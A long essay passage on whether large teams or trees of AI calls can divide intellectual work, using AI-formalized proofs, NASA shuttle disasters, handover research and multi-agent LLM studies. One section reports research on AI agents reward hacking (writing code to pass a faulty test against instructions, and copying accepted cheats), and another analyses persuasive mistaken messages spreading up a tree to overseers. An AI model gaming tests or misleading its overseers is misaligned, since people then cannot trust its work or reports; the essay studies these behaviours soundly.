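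On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, finding answers even slightly closer to optimal than standard methods guarantee is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof came with a Lean version. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for years, found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help.

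The Unique Games proof shows that machine checking can establish a result before anyone understands it. It is much weaker evidence about dividing work. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results took about three hours each on average of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, too little for a swarm of thousands of agents.

In the autumn of 2026, an AI startup also formalized the classification of the finite simple groups in Lean, finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

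### Proving the wrong statement

Lean checks each proof, so readers do not need to trust the contributors or know how they found the proof. A stranger's proof is as good as a famous mathematician's if it passes. Formal checking alone would not have protected xz's users, because someone would also have had to state precisely what the program must never do and check the same files that people installed.

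Somebody must also check that a theorem stated in Lean is the one people think it is. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026, on Mastodon). One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

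Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. If so, the Lean proof can still establish its own theorem, but it does not confirm the argument in the paper. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. That result covers all possible texts and matters less when a statement is short. The statement of another OpenAI theorem, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines of Lean and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so an expert can quickly compare it with the original.

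Prove2Me uses this difference in length. People check only the main theorem, its definitions and a few milestone lemmas. To help them, an agent that has not seen the source translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two versions. Agents can add thousands of other lemmas without human review, because a badly chosen lemma may waste time but cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof of the main theorem.

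Someone working on a single lemma can waste considerable time because they may not be able to tell whether it is hard or false. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent that left out a condition at the end of a long definition. A later proof kept failing, and the agent could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the dependencies back to the missing condition. When agents inherited a faulty statement, they tended to work around it instead of correcting it. Prove2Me reduces this problem by letting agents submit disproofs. In the sensitivity project, one agent proposed a lemma, another disproved it, and the first agent then added the missing condition.

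Choosing good definitions is harder still. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) gave an agent a textbook proof of a theorem in algebraic geometry and a Lean statement they had written. The agent produced a complete proof in about 5,000 lines. They could trust the theorem without reading those lines, but one of them, a Lean expert, read them anyway to see whether other mathematicians could build on them. The expert thought only one of the agent's 62 definitions was done properly. Most of the others were of little use outside this proof. The agent then made all the specific changes to theorem statements that the expert asked for, but its definitions did not noticeably improve.

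People and agents also seem to choose different work. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) found that agents treat every "sorry" as a request for help, even where people left the gap on purpose. About three quarters of the definitions that agents edited did not depend on anything else they changed at the same time, compared with about one third for people. People more often changed several connected definitions together, much as Netscape's team did with code when it reorganized Mozilla.

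That kind of work is slow to check. The expert took a week to review 5,000 lines, and at that pace would need fifty years to review the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof.

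## Knowledge lost between levels and between people

When a proof would take fifty years to read, people rely on what others tell them about it. Managers depend on reports about most of the work below them, and anyone who takes over a job depends on what the previous person tells them. The critics of factored cognition expect these handovers to lose something important even when everyone means well. Williamson made the same assumption in his formula for control loss.

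A summary can leave out a fact that later matters. The sender can have a motive to soften the message or keep quiet. The recipient can lack the background to understand even a complete message. If everyone were honest and shared one aim, bad motives should cause fewer losses, but the other two kinds of loss might not shrink.

### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, made the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the contract. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from participants' testimony.

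Thiokol's engineers had learned that afternoon that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. On the coldest earlier launch, with O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. In a teleconference, the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained why cold might be to blame. Pressure opens the joint slightly within a fraction of a second of ignition. The first ring has to move quickly to close the gap, but cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. If the first ring took too long, the joint might have opened too far for the second ring to seal it.

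Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. Marshall's managers objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

Thiokol's staff then left the line to confer. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of launching, and he and a colleague kept arguing against it. A senior vice president told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend the launch. When the teleconference resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

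| Who | What they heard about the seals |
| --- | --- |
| Marshall managers on the call | At first, not to launch below 53°F; later, that cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, so Thiokol recommended launching |
| Marshall's director, at 5 a.m. | Some people at Thiokol had advised against launching in the cold, but everyone now agreed there was no problem |
| Four senior officials, including the launch director | Nothing about Thiokol's objections |

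The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Seventeen missing flights

Even the people on the call did not see the best evidence. The managers compared the temperatures of the seven flights on which heat or gas had affected the O-rings. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights with no trouble:

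| O-ring temperature | Flights with O-ring trouble | Flights without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with trouble would be about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the results. The pattern is still strong, but people could miss it without anyone hiding anything, because investigators of damage naturally list only the flights that had damage. Boisjoly believed that cold was dangerous, but when Marshall's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

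NASA's records also lost information. In July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup ring, NASA put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row, and the top shuttle officials did not know. In December a Thiokol engineer asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although his team was still trying to fix it. He told the commission he did this "because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff then marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, and the problem did not come up at Challenger's final readiness review.

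### Pressure or habit?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Lund's testimony supports this. Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, Lund said, the company felt it had to prove they would fail, which it could not do.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. O-ring damage surprised the engineers at first, but they studied it, decided that the seals still had a safety margin, and kept flying. When worse damage appeared, they did the same, until damage that would once have alarmed them seemed normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She also argues that the division of work among companies, NASA centers and levels of management created what she calls structural secrecy,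 scattering the warning signs so that few people could see them together even though nobody was concealing them.

A phone call that night fits Vaughan's account well. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, a senior shuttle official, that storms might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he did not mention the seals. NASA had a written guideline about weather in the recovery area but none about the temperature of the joints, so Mulloy considered the seals a matter for his own level, which he thought had been resolved. If he had been trying to hide problems, he probably would not have called Aldrich at all.

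Pressure is the better explanation for Thiokol's reversal, but Vaughan better explains why NASA had kept flying with damaged seals and why the dispute never went above Marshall. Without a customer to please, Thiokol would probably have kept to its first recommendation, which Hardy had said he would not overrule, and Challenger would not have launched that morning. But NASA would still have had boosters with a faulty joint, and O-ring trouble had also occurred on three of the 20 warmer flights.

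In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one. Feynman suggested that the managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to secure funding or sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with the engineers.

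Rank does not explain all of the disagreement. Marshall's engineers put the probability of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, and the manufacturer's engineers put it at 1 in 10,000. An outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them. The probability of two or more losses would have been about 39% if the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, and about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

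### Columbia and Starliner

The second loss was Columbia. During its launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted outside help photographing the wing in orbit. NASA staff made three requests for images, and managers acted on none of them.

The team analyzing the strike sent its request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers thought it was something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. When the team heard that managers had said no, it did not realize that they were partly responding to another group's earlier request. The team had also just taken over the damage-prediction software from more experienced analysts. The software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but the team judged this too pessimistic. Managers heard the team's reassuring conclusion without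 a full account of the uncertainties. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven.

Some team members later said they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. People could also send a request through the wrong office or misunderstand a refusal without any bad motive. NASA's safety staff should have provided a separate check, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that the staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

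In June 2024, five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard. The capsule temporarily lost the ability to move forward, but four of the thrusters recovered and it docked. NASA later brought it back without the astronauts, who returned on a SpaceX craft in March 2025.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes NASA's report on the flight. The report's organizational findings are based on 66 interviews. One interviewee compared dissent to "pushing a rock uphill". Some felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, just as Thiokol's engineers had felt they had to prove the boosters unsafe.

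The investigators blamed part of the problem on the program's desire to have two companies able to carry astronauts, which led it to accept more risk. NASA acknowledges that this goal influenced engineering decisions. The investigators also found that a hands-off approach to the contract had left NASA without enough knowledge of the spacecraft. Complete honesty would not have supplied that knowledge, just as it would not have restored the engine makers' understanding of gearboxes. The objections had more effect this time, since the astronauts did not have to ride home in Starliner.

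The investigators also wanted NASA to formally classify the flight as a serious mishap, so that its databases would include the flight and later teams could learn from it. NASA took 21 months to do so, partly because its reporting rules were ambiguous, according to NASA's Office of Inspector General.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called people's reluctance to deliver bad news the MUM effect, short for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". In their 1970 experiment, participants learned that somebody who had not yet arrived should call home about good or bad news. They were more willing to pass on the good news. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other reasons for silence, such as an obvious punishment for the messenger.

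Messengers might hesitate to share bad news because they fear looking bad or because they dislike hurting people. Most early experiments supported the first explanation, but Dibble (2008) points out in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* that those experiments usually involved strangers. In Dibble's study of 165 people, one person reported a fake test score to another. Messengers waited longer before reporting a low score, whether the other person was a close friend or a stranger.

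A later experiment, reported in *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017), asked students to imagine accidentally seeing a close friend's exam result. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did. Kindness can therefore keep people quiet too, so a shared aim would not necessarily make them more forthcoming.

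Finders of lost postcards had even less reason to fear blame. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979), researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned fewer postcards with bad news than with good news, except in Madrid. When it was unimportant, they returned about the same number of each.

These experiments measure how people handle a single message, usually with little at stake for them, so they are weak evidence about large organizations. They also explain little of what happened on the night before Challenger's launch, when Thiokol's engineers argued for hours. They may be more relevant to the months before, when another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the seals. Asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately,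 not to the right people."

### Forgetting how to build a plane

An organization can also lose knowledge when people leave or stop practicing what they know. The economist Lanier Benkard measured this loss at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 airliners. When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, the labor needed for each plane went up. In the usual model of learning, it would have kept falling as workers gained experience.

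Benkard therefore let experience fade. In his 2000 paper, Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience each month:

experience next month = 0.96 × experience this month + planes built this month.

After a year without production, 61% of a factory's experience would remain. At a steady rate of production, experience levels off at 25 times the monthly output. A factory that builds two planes a month ends up with the experience of about 50 planes. If it slows to one plane every two months, its experience eventually falls to 12.5 planes. If doubling experience cut labor per plane by 20%, to take an illustrative figure, the slower factory would need 56% more labor for each plane.

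Forgetting was one reason Lockheed's costs rose. Another was that the company introduced a new version of the L-1011, and experience with the old one only partly carried over.

Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple found much faster forgetting in a 1995 study of 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania. Their estimates imply that a store lost roughly half its know-how within a month. High staff turnover may explain much of this, though estimates this large may also reflect other changes in the stores. Stores learned from others with the same owner but not from stores with different owners, perhaps because the owners had little reason to help one another or because their staff seldom talked. The study does not clearly separate these two explanations.

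Honesty and a shared aim would prevent little of this forgetting. Stores with different owners might share more knowledge, but an experienced cook who left would still take some skill with them.

### Documents without their authors

Written instructions could replace some of what people forget, but they were inadequate for Fogbank, a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. Workers at Oak Ridge made it in the 1980s, and the government needed more in the 2000s to refurbish warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Problems in restoring production cost the government an extra $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead.

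Better records would have solved only part of the problem. Engineers rebuilt the process for making Fogbank and still had trouble getting the right material. According to an account from Los Alamos, they eventually discovered that it depended on an impurity that modern cleaning methods removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could have answered every question honestly without mentioning it.

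The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that documents cannot convey everything, even when their authors understand the work. In his view, programmers build a "theory" of their program, meaning the ability to explain why each part is as it is, how it relates to the activity it supports, and how best to change it. They might recognize that a new request resembles something the program already does, but they could not write down rules that cover every such resemblance.

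Naur described a group that had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group that wanted to extend it had the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group. But they repeatedly proposed patches that would have spoiled the design, sometimes overlooking features that the documentation discussed at length. The original programmers spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple changes that fitted the existing structure. Later programmers worked without the original group's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure useless.

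Naur concluded that new programmers cannot rebuild the theory from documents alone and might do better to write a new program. A few cases can't support so strong a conclusion, since people do sometimes learn to maintain unfamiliar code by reading and testing it. But the compiler case is good evidence for the critics' claim that handovers lose knowledge even without a conflict of interest. The second group could ask questions but did not know which ones to ask. They benefited when someone who understood the design looked at their proposed changes.

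### A better handover

Hospitals have the best evidence that people can reduce these losses. When doctors change shifts, the doctor leaving has to tell the next one about each patient. The I-PASS program gives them a fixed order for doing so:

- **Illness severity:** how sick the patient is and whether the patient needs close watching.
- **Patient summary:** what brought the patient in, what has happened since and the treatment plan.
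- **Action list:** what the next doctor must do, and when.
- **Situation awareness and contingency planning:** what might go wrong and what to do if it does.
- **Synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor asks questions and repeats the main points back.

The contingency plan gives the incoming doctor background that a list of facts would leave out. For example, a temperature of 38.5°C may be expected in one patient and a reason to start antibiotics in another. When the incoming doctor repeats the main points, the departing doctor can catch misunderstandings, much as the compiler's developers did by reviewing proposed changes.

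Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the program in children's wards at nine American and Canadian hospitals and published the results in 2014. They compared six months before the program with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

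If the later patients had been healthier, unpreventable harm should have fallen too. The doctors who classified the incidents also did not know which period each came from. But the study had no control hospitals, so other improvements in care could explain some of the change. The program also included training, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, and the researchers could not tell how much each part contributed. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals.

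Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the program. The doctors had no obvious reason to mislead the colleagues taking over their patients. If the program caused most of the improvement, many errors had come from poor handovers between people who already shared an aim, and better handovers prevented them without changing anyone's motives.

Doctors have handed over enough patients to know roughly what the next doctor will need, and the five I-PASS headings suit nearly every patient. A list like this would not have prompted Oak Ridge's workers to mention the impurity in Fogbank.

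## Differences between organizations and trees of AI calls

Doctors lose information when they hand over patients, even when they share an aim, and a tree of AI calls consists largely of handovers. This seems to count against premise 3, which holds that such a tree can also meet the conditions under which divided work succeeds. But a tree lacks much of what holds organizations back, including salaries, careers and staff turnover.

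### Wentworth's criticism

John Wentworth described his 2022 criticism as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He argued that bureaucracies work badly, even though most people in them are decent and trying to help, because they have too few good interfaces and too few people who can coordinate work. People seldom find a clean way to split a problem that nobody has split before, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money. Lawyers, accountants and programmers already earn high pay for a related service, translating between what people want and a complicated system.

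One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who asks a lawyer to write a contract. The owner knows what the business needs but little law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. They have the same goal, and people have had centuries to improve the arrangement. Wentworth still expects that an owner who also knew contract law would usually get a better contract.

Wentworth also cited an experiment by Ought in which people worked in a relay on problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had a few minutes and then passed a shared document to the next. A participant told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating one another's work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone.

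This is good evidence that a few minutes is too short for such problems, but weaker evidence about longer turns. Rohin Shah, another AI alignment researcher, had predicted much of the result because explaining a half-solved problem takes so long. He said he would have been more optimistic with 30 minutes per person.

When someone objected that companies obviously achieve more than individuals, Wentworth replied that a hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours. Factored cognition requires the group to succeed without any one person doing a large part of the thinking. He added that examples of problems that split well, such as those on an assembly line, are not enough, because a project can fail if it has a single subproblem that nobody can split without missing something crucial.

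Wentworth also thinks that some judgments cannot be delegated. Someone who cannot tell a real expert from an impressive fraud probably cannot tell who else could, so hiring more advisers doesn't help. Another participant suggested sending the whole question to many independent teams and having others criticize their answers. Wentworth replied that watching those teams would not reveal a question that none of them had thought to ask. He accepted that a person thinking alone has the same problem, so it limits what a tree can add but is not unique to trees.

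### Replies from Dai and Shah

Wei Dai pointed to two differences between organizations and HCH. Members of organizations have conflicting interests, and they are expensive. Wentworth answered the first point from experience. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who shared a goal and seldom fought over credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. (He and Dai also disagreed about whether people with one goal would still need prices.)

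Wentworth reasoned that if hiring more coordinators solved these problems, firms would spend a large part of their budgets on them. They don't, which suggests that extra coordinators soon stop helping. But he also suggested that managers may avoid hiring people who would compete with them for influence, and he accepted that the best coordinators are extremely expensive.

Shah gave further reasons for optimism. Identical agents trained to do one task should have less office politics. Designers can work out an elaborate protocol once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. A tree could also be far larger than any organization. If each worker asks two subquestions and developers repeat the training cycle of iterated amplification 100 times, the final model approximates a tree of about 2^100 workers, or a million trillion trillion, though Shah thought the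 approximation would probably be poor.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that a plan relying on protocols should make them central and that researchers should be testing them on people now. He rejected the point about size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size helps only if adding workers already helps at least slightly at each stage.

Both men thought a small team of copies of themselves would do better than a single copy. That is enough for the weak version of the conclusion, in which training exploits even a modest gain from teamwork. But Wentworth imagined his copies working in person in small teams, and thought they would refuse to form a bureaucracy.

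### Persuasive messages in an honest tree

Wentworth also argued that a tree could mislead the person at the top even if every worker were honest. A worker far down might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, giving a persuasive but mistaken argument. Workers higher up have to choose what to pass on, so the messages that reach the top will tend to be those they feel they must pass on, whether or not the messages are true. A bigger tree produces more messages to choose from.

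Suppose each worker asks ten subquestions, one in a thousand workers at the bottom sends up such a message, and workers who receive one pass it on a fifth of the time. Each worker has ten chances to receive one, so the share of workers sending one up roughly doubles with each level, reaching about 6% after six levels and about half after ten. If workers passed on only one such message in twenty, the share would halve at each level and the messages would die out. In general, the messages spread if the chance of passing one on is greater than one divided by the number of subquestions.

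Better checking can therefore stop the spread, even in a huge tree. But copies of one model may be bad at checking each other, because an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the next. An organization is more likely to include someone who isn't persuaded. Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for this danger, but he wasn't confident that they would avoid it.

### Motives

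AI agents have no promotions to win, so trees have fewer problems with motives than organizations do. This advantage is smaller than one might hope, because agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

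Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is a partial test of Wentworth's argument about selection, since a bad answer spread even though no agent had a career to advance. But the cheat was also the only code in view that passed the test, so agents may have copied it as a working method. The result also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, honest warnings held the rate of cheating on the first problem to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

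A strict tree would stop these cheats from spreading this way, because its workers never see what others at the same level have written. Short memories also help. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if it had not.

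### Cost

Trees have a clearer advantage in cost. The *Nautical Almanac* could afford two people to compute each month's tables and a third to compare their results, but it is affordable to run dozens of AI attempts at every step of a tree.

The million-step run of the Towers of Hanoi shows how well an AI system can avoid errors by repeating inexpensive calls and voting on the answers. In the voting scheme used by Meyerson and colleagues, the number of votes by which an answer must lead to win grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If an agent gets one move in a hundred wrong, the required lead is four votes for a million moves and only seven for a trillion.

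No company could pay several people to check every step of a job that long. But every agent's prompt included the winning strategy. Like de Prony's human computers, the agents followed a method somebody else had chosen, so the run tested only their ability to carry out a plan, not to make one.

Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting agents do the splitting. Some agents proposed ways to break a large multiplication problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The early results were promising, but people have known how to split multiplication problems for centuries.

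Dai's point about coordinators is therefore strongest when someone can easily compare or check answers. Wentworth's reply is strongest when nobody can tell which way of dividing the problem is better, because a hundred attempts would then produce a hundred proposals with no reliable way to choose among them.

### Memory and conversation

An engineer in the same discussion described design teams he had worked on. Ten people could design a better product than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explained things to one another and ended up with heavily overlapping knowledge. He was sure the project would collapse if they were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time. The best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and the best solution to a chip problem was sometimes to notice that the customer needed something slightly different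 from what everyone had thought. These connections are hard to make unless one person knows about both parts.

His account fits much of the evidence from human teams. The *Palau*'s recorder and the London Underground's information assistants also relied on knowing their colleagues' jobs. Organizations therefore have an advantage over a strict tree because their members can talk to each other, while the tree's workers exchange only questions and answers. Designers can let workers ask for clarification or look up the question above their own, but each addition gives workers more context to absorb and makes the tree more like an ordinary team.

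Organizations and trees each have some advantages in memory. Employees learn on the job, while a worker in a tree normally starts fresh, without any lessons from earlier mistakes on the same project. But all copies of a model share the same general education and vocabulary, so a tree may not need the translator that some companies need between sales and engineering. Models also don't retire, as the Fogbank experts did. Developers can also use a tree's experience to train the next model, as iterated amplification does.

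On balance, organizations still have the advantage in memory when the important knowledge is about one project. Retraining a model takes much longer than telling a colleague what went wrong this morning. Notes are quicker than retraining, but Vaid's results suggest that they carry over less of an agent's behavior than continuing the same conversation does. This was useful when the behavior was cheating, but an agent could lose good habits in the same way.

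### Contact with experiment

Organizations can discover their mistakes by running experiments. At Los Alamos, discussion could not have replaced Segrè's measurement of reactor-made plutonium. In HCH as originally conceived, people mainly think and consult one another, so they have no comparable way to find out that they are wrong. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a group of copies that could run experiments. Another participant pointed out that experiments might also limit the spread of persuasive but false messages, because workers could test a claim instead of judging how convincing it sounds.

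Organizations have an advantage in testing their work, but designers can remove much of it by giving AI agents access to tests. Agents already run programs and check proofs with the Lean kernel. Trees are still at a disadvantage when a test is slow or expensive, such as flying a new aircraft. A tree can generate thousands of designs in an afternoon, but somebody has to decide which one to build, and adding more workers to the tree does not shorten the test flight.

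### Diversity

Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies with the same blind spot, all three will miss the same 10%, and the second and third checkers add nothing. If half of each checker's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% of errors will get past all three, and adding more checkers with that blind spot won't reduce the share below 5%.

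Different models are not fully independent either. In the 2026 benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

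*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.25 between pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses have that correlation, both will miss 3.25% of errors, instead of the 1% expected from independent checkers.

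Mixing models can still help. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), a team of AI agents searched for a proof of an open problem while models from different developers checked the attempts. A Gemini model approved three of twelve attempts, and a GPT model rejected all three. But *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents working together overlooked similar security flaws in code, and that mixing models didn't noticeably help. The results may differ because checkers stay more independent if they don't read one another's work, but twelve attempts are too few to be sure.

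The Towers of Hanoi run also had some correlated errors. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times, but in the full run a few moves were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these errors by discarding overly long or badly formatted answers, which were often signs of confusion.

Voting lowers accuracy when a model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gets a step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers all agree, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%.

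Organizations have an advantage over trees of AI calls because they can draw on more varied workers. A company can hire someone from another profession, while a tree's designer can mix models or reword the question. But people with the same training share blind spots too, as when several of de Prony's human computers returned the same wrong number.

### AI teams organized like companies

Researchers have begun testing whether structures borrowed from companies suit AI agents. These experiments are relevant to premise 3, but most involve a few agents on fairly short tasks, so they provide little evidence about very large trees.

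Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents titles such as chief executive and reviewer. They compared a company-style hierarchy, in which one layer planned, a second did the work and a third prepared the final answer, with a flat group whose agents discussed the task as equals. The hierarchy scored higher in seven of nine combinations of model and test, and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process).

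The hierarchy's largest gains came on a reading test in which some questions had no answer in the passage. The flat teams almost never declined to answer those questions, while the hierarchy declined 19% to 37% of them. On a test of reasoning about long stories, the flat team did better than the hierarchy with two of the three models.

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared two ways of organizing AI agents. In the first, a central coordinator assigned roles to the other agents. In the second, the agents worked one after another, and each saw everything the earlier ones had produced before choosing its own role or deciding not to contribute. With 16 agents, the second method scored 12% to 14% higher than the first on all three models tested.

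The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In Dochkina's pilot, agents that chose their roles at the same time did worse than the coordinator's team, so she also found that some imposed order helps. In her most successful arrangement, later agents saw all the earlier work, so it is poor evidence for factored cognition but fits the engineer's view that teams need overlapping knowledge. Her tasks were artificial, and an AI model graded the results. In a separate test on simple tasks, increasing the number of agents from 64 to 256 did not improve quality.

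Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that the best agent to hold accountable for the result depended on the model family. None of their ways of combining agents clearly beat the strongest single model. These results are tentative because each test had only ten questions, but they are a reason to test an organization chart on the models that will fill its positions before copying it.

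Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, offer a broader test. They compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, keeping the total amount of computation roughly equal:

| Task | Team scores relative to a single agent |
| --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 57% to 81% higher |
| Web research | 35% lower to 9% higher |
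| Office tasks | 11% lower to 6% higher |
| Fixing software | 2% to 15% lower |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 39% to 70% lower |

Financial analysis suited teams because agents could investigate different sources at the same time, but in the Minecraft tasks each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although the first two jobs were hardly necessary. Simon's account of near-decomposability predicts this pattern, which appeared here even though the agents had no office politics.

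Giving teams and single agents equal computation is a fair comparison for a buyer, but a harsh test of factored cognition, whose supporters expect to use many more workers than an efficient team would. Because total computation was fixed, each team member had fewer rounds of work than a single agent. The teams' losses might therefore shrink if they had more computation, though that would not make the recipe and inventory jobs any more useful.

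Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams without a central checker and 4.4-fold in teams with one. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. The task failure rate rose much less, to roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times the single-agent rate. Coordination itself also adds overhead, as Brooks would have expected. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) suggests that clearly structured communication can limit this overhead as teams grow.

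### Workers that can do more than a day's work

In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent alone succeeded on more than 45% of tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, so a task that once needed a team may now need only one agent.

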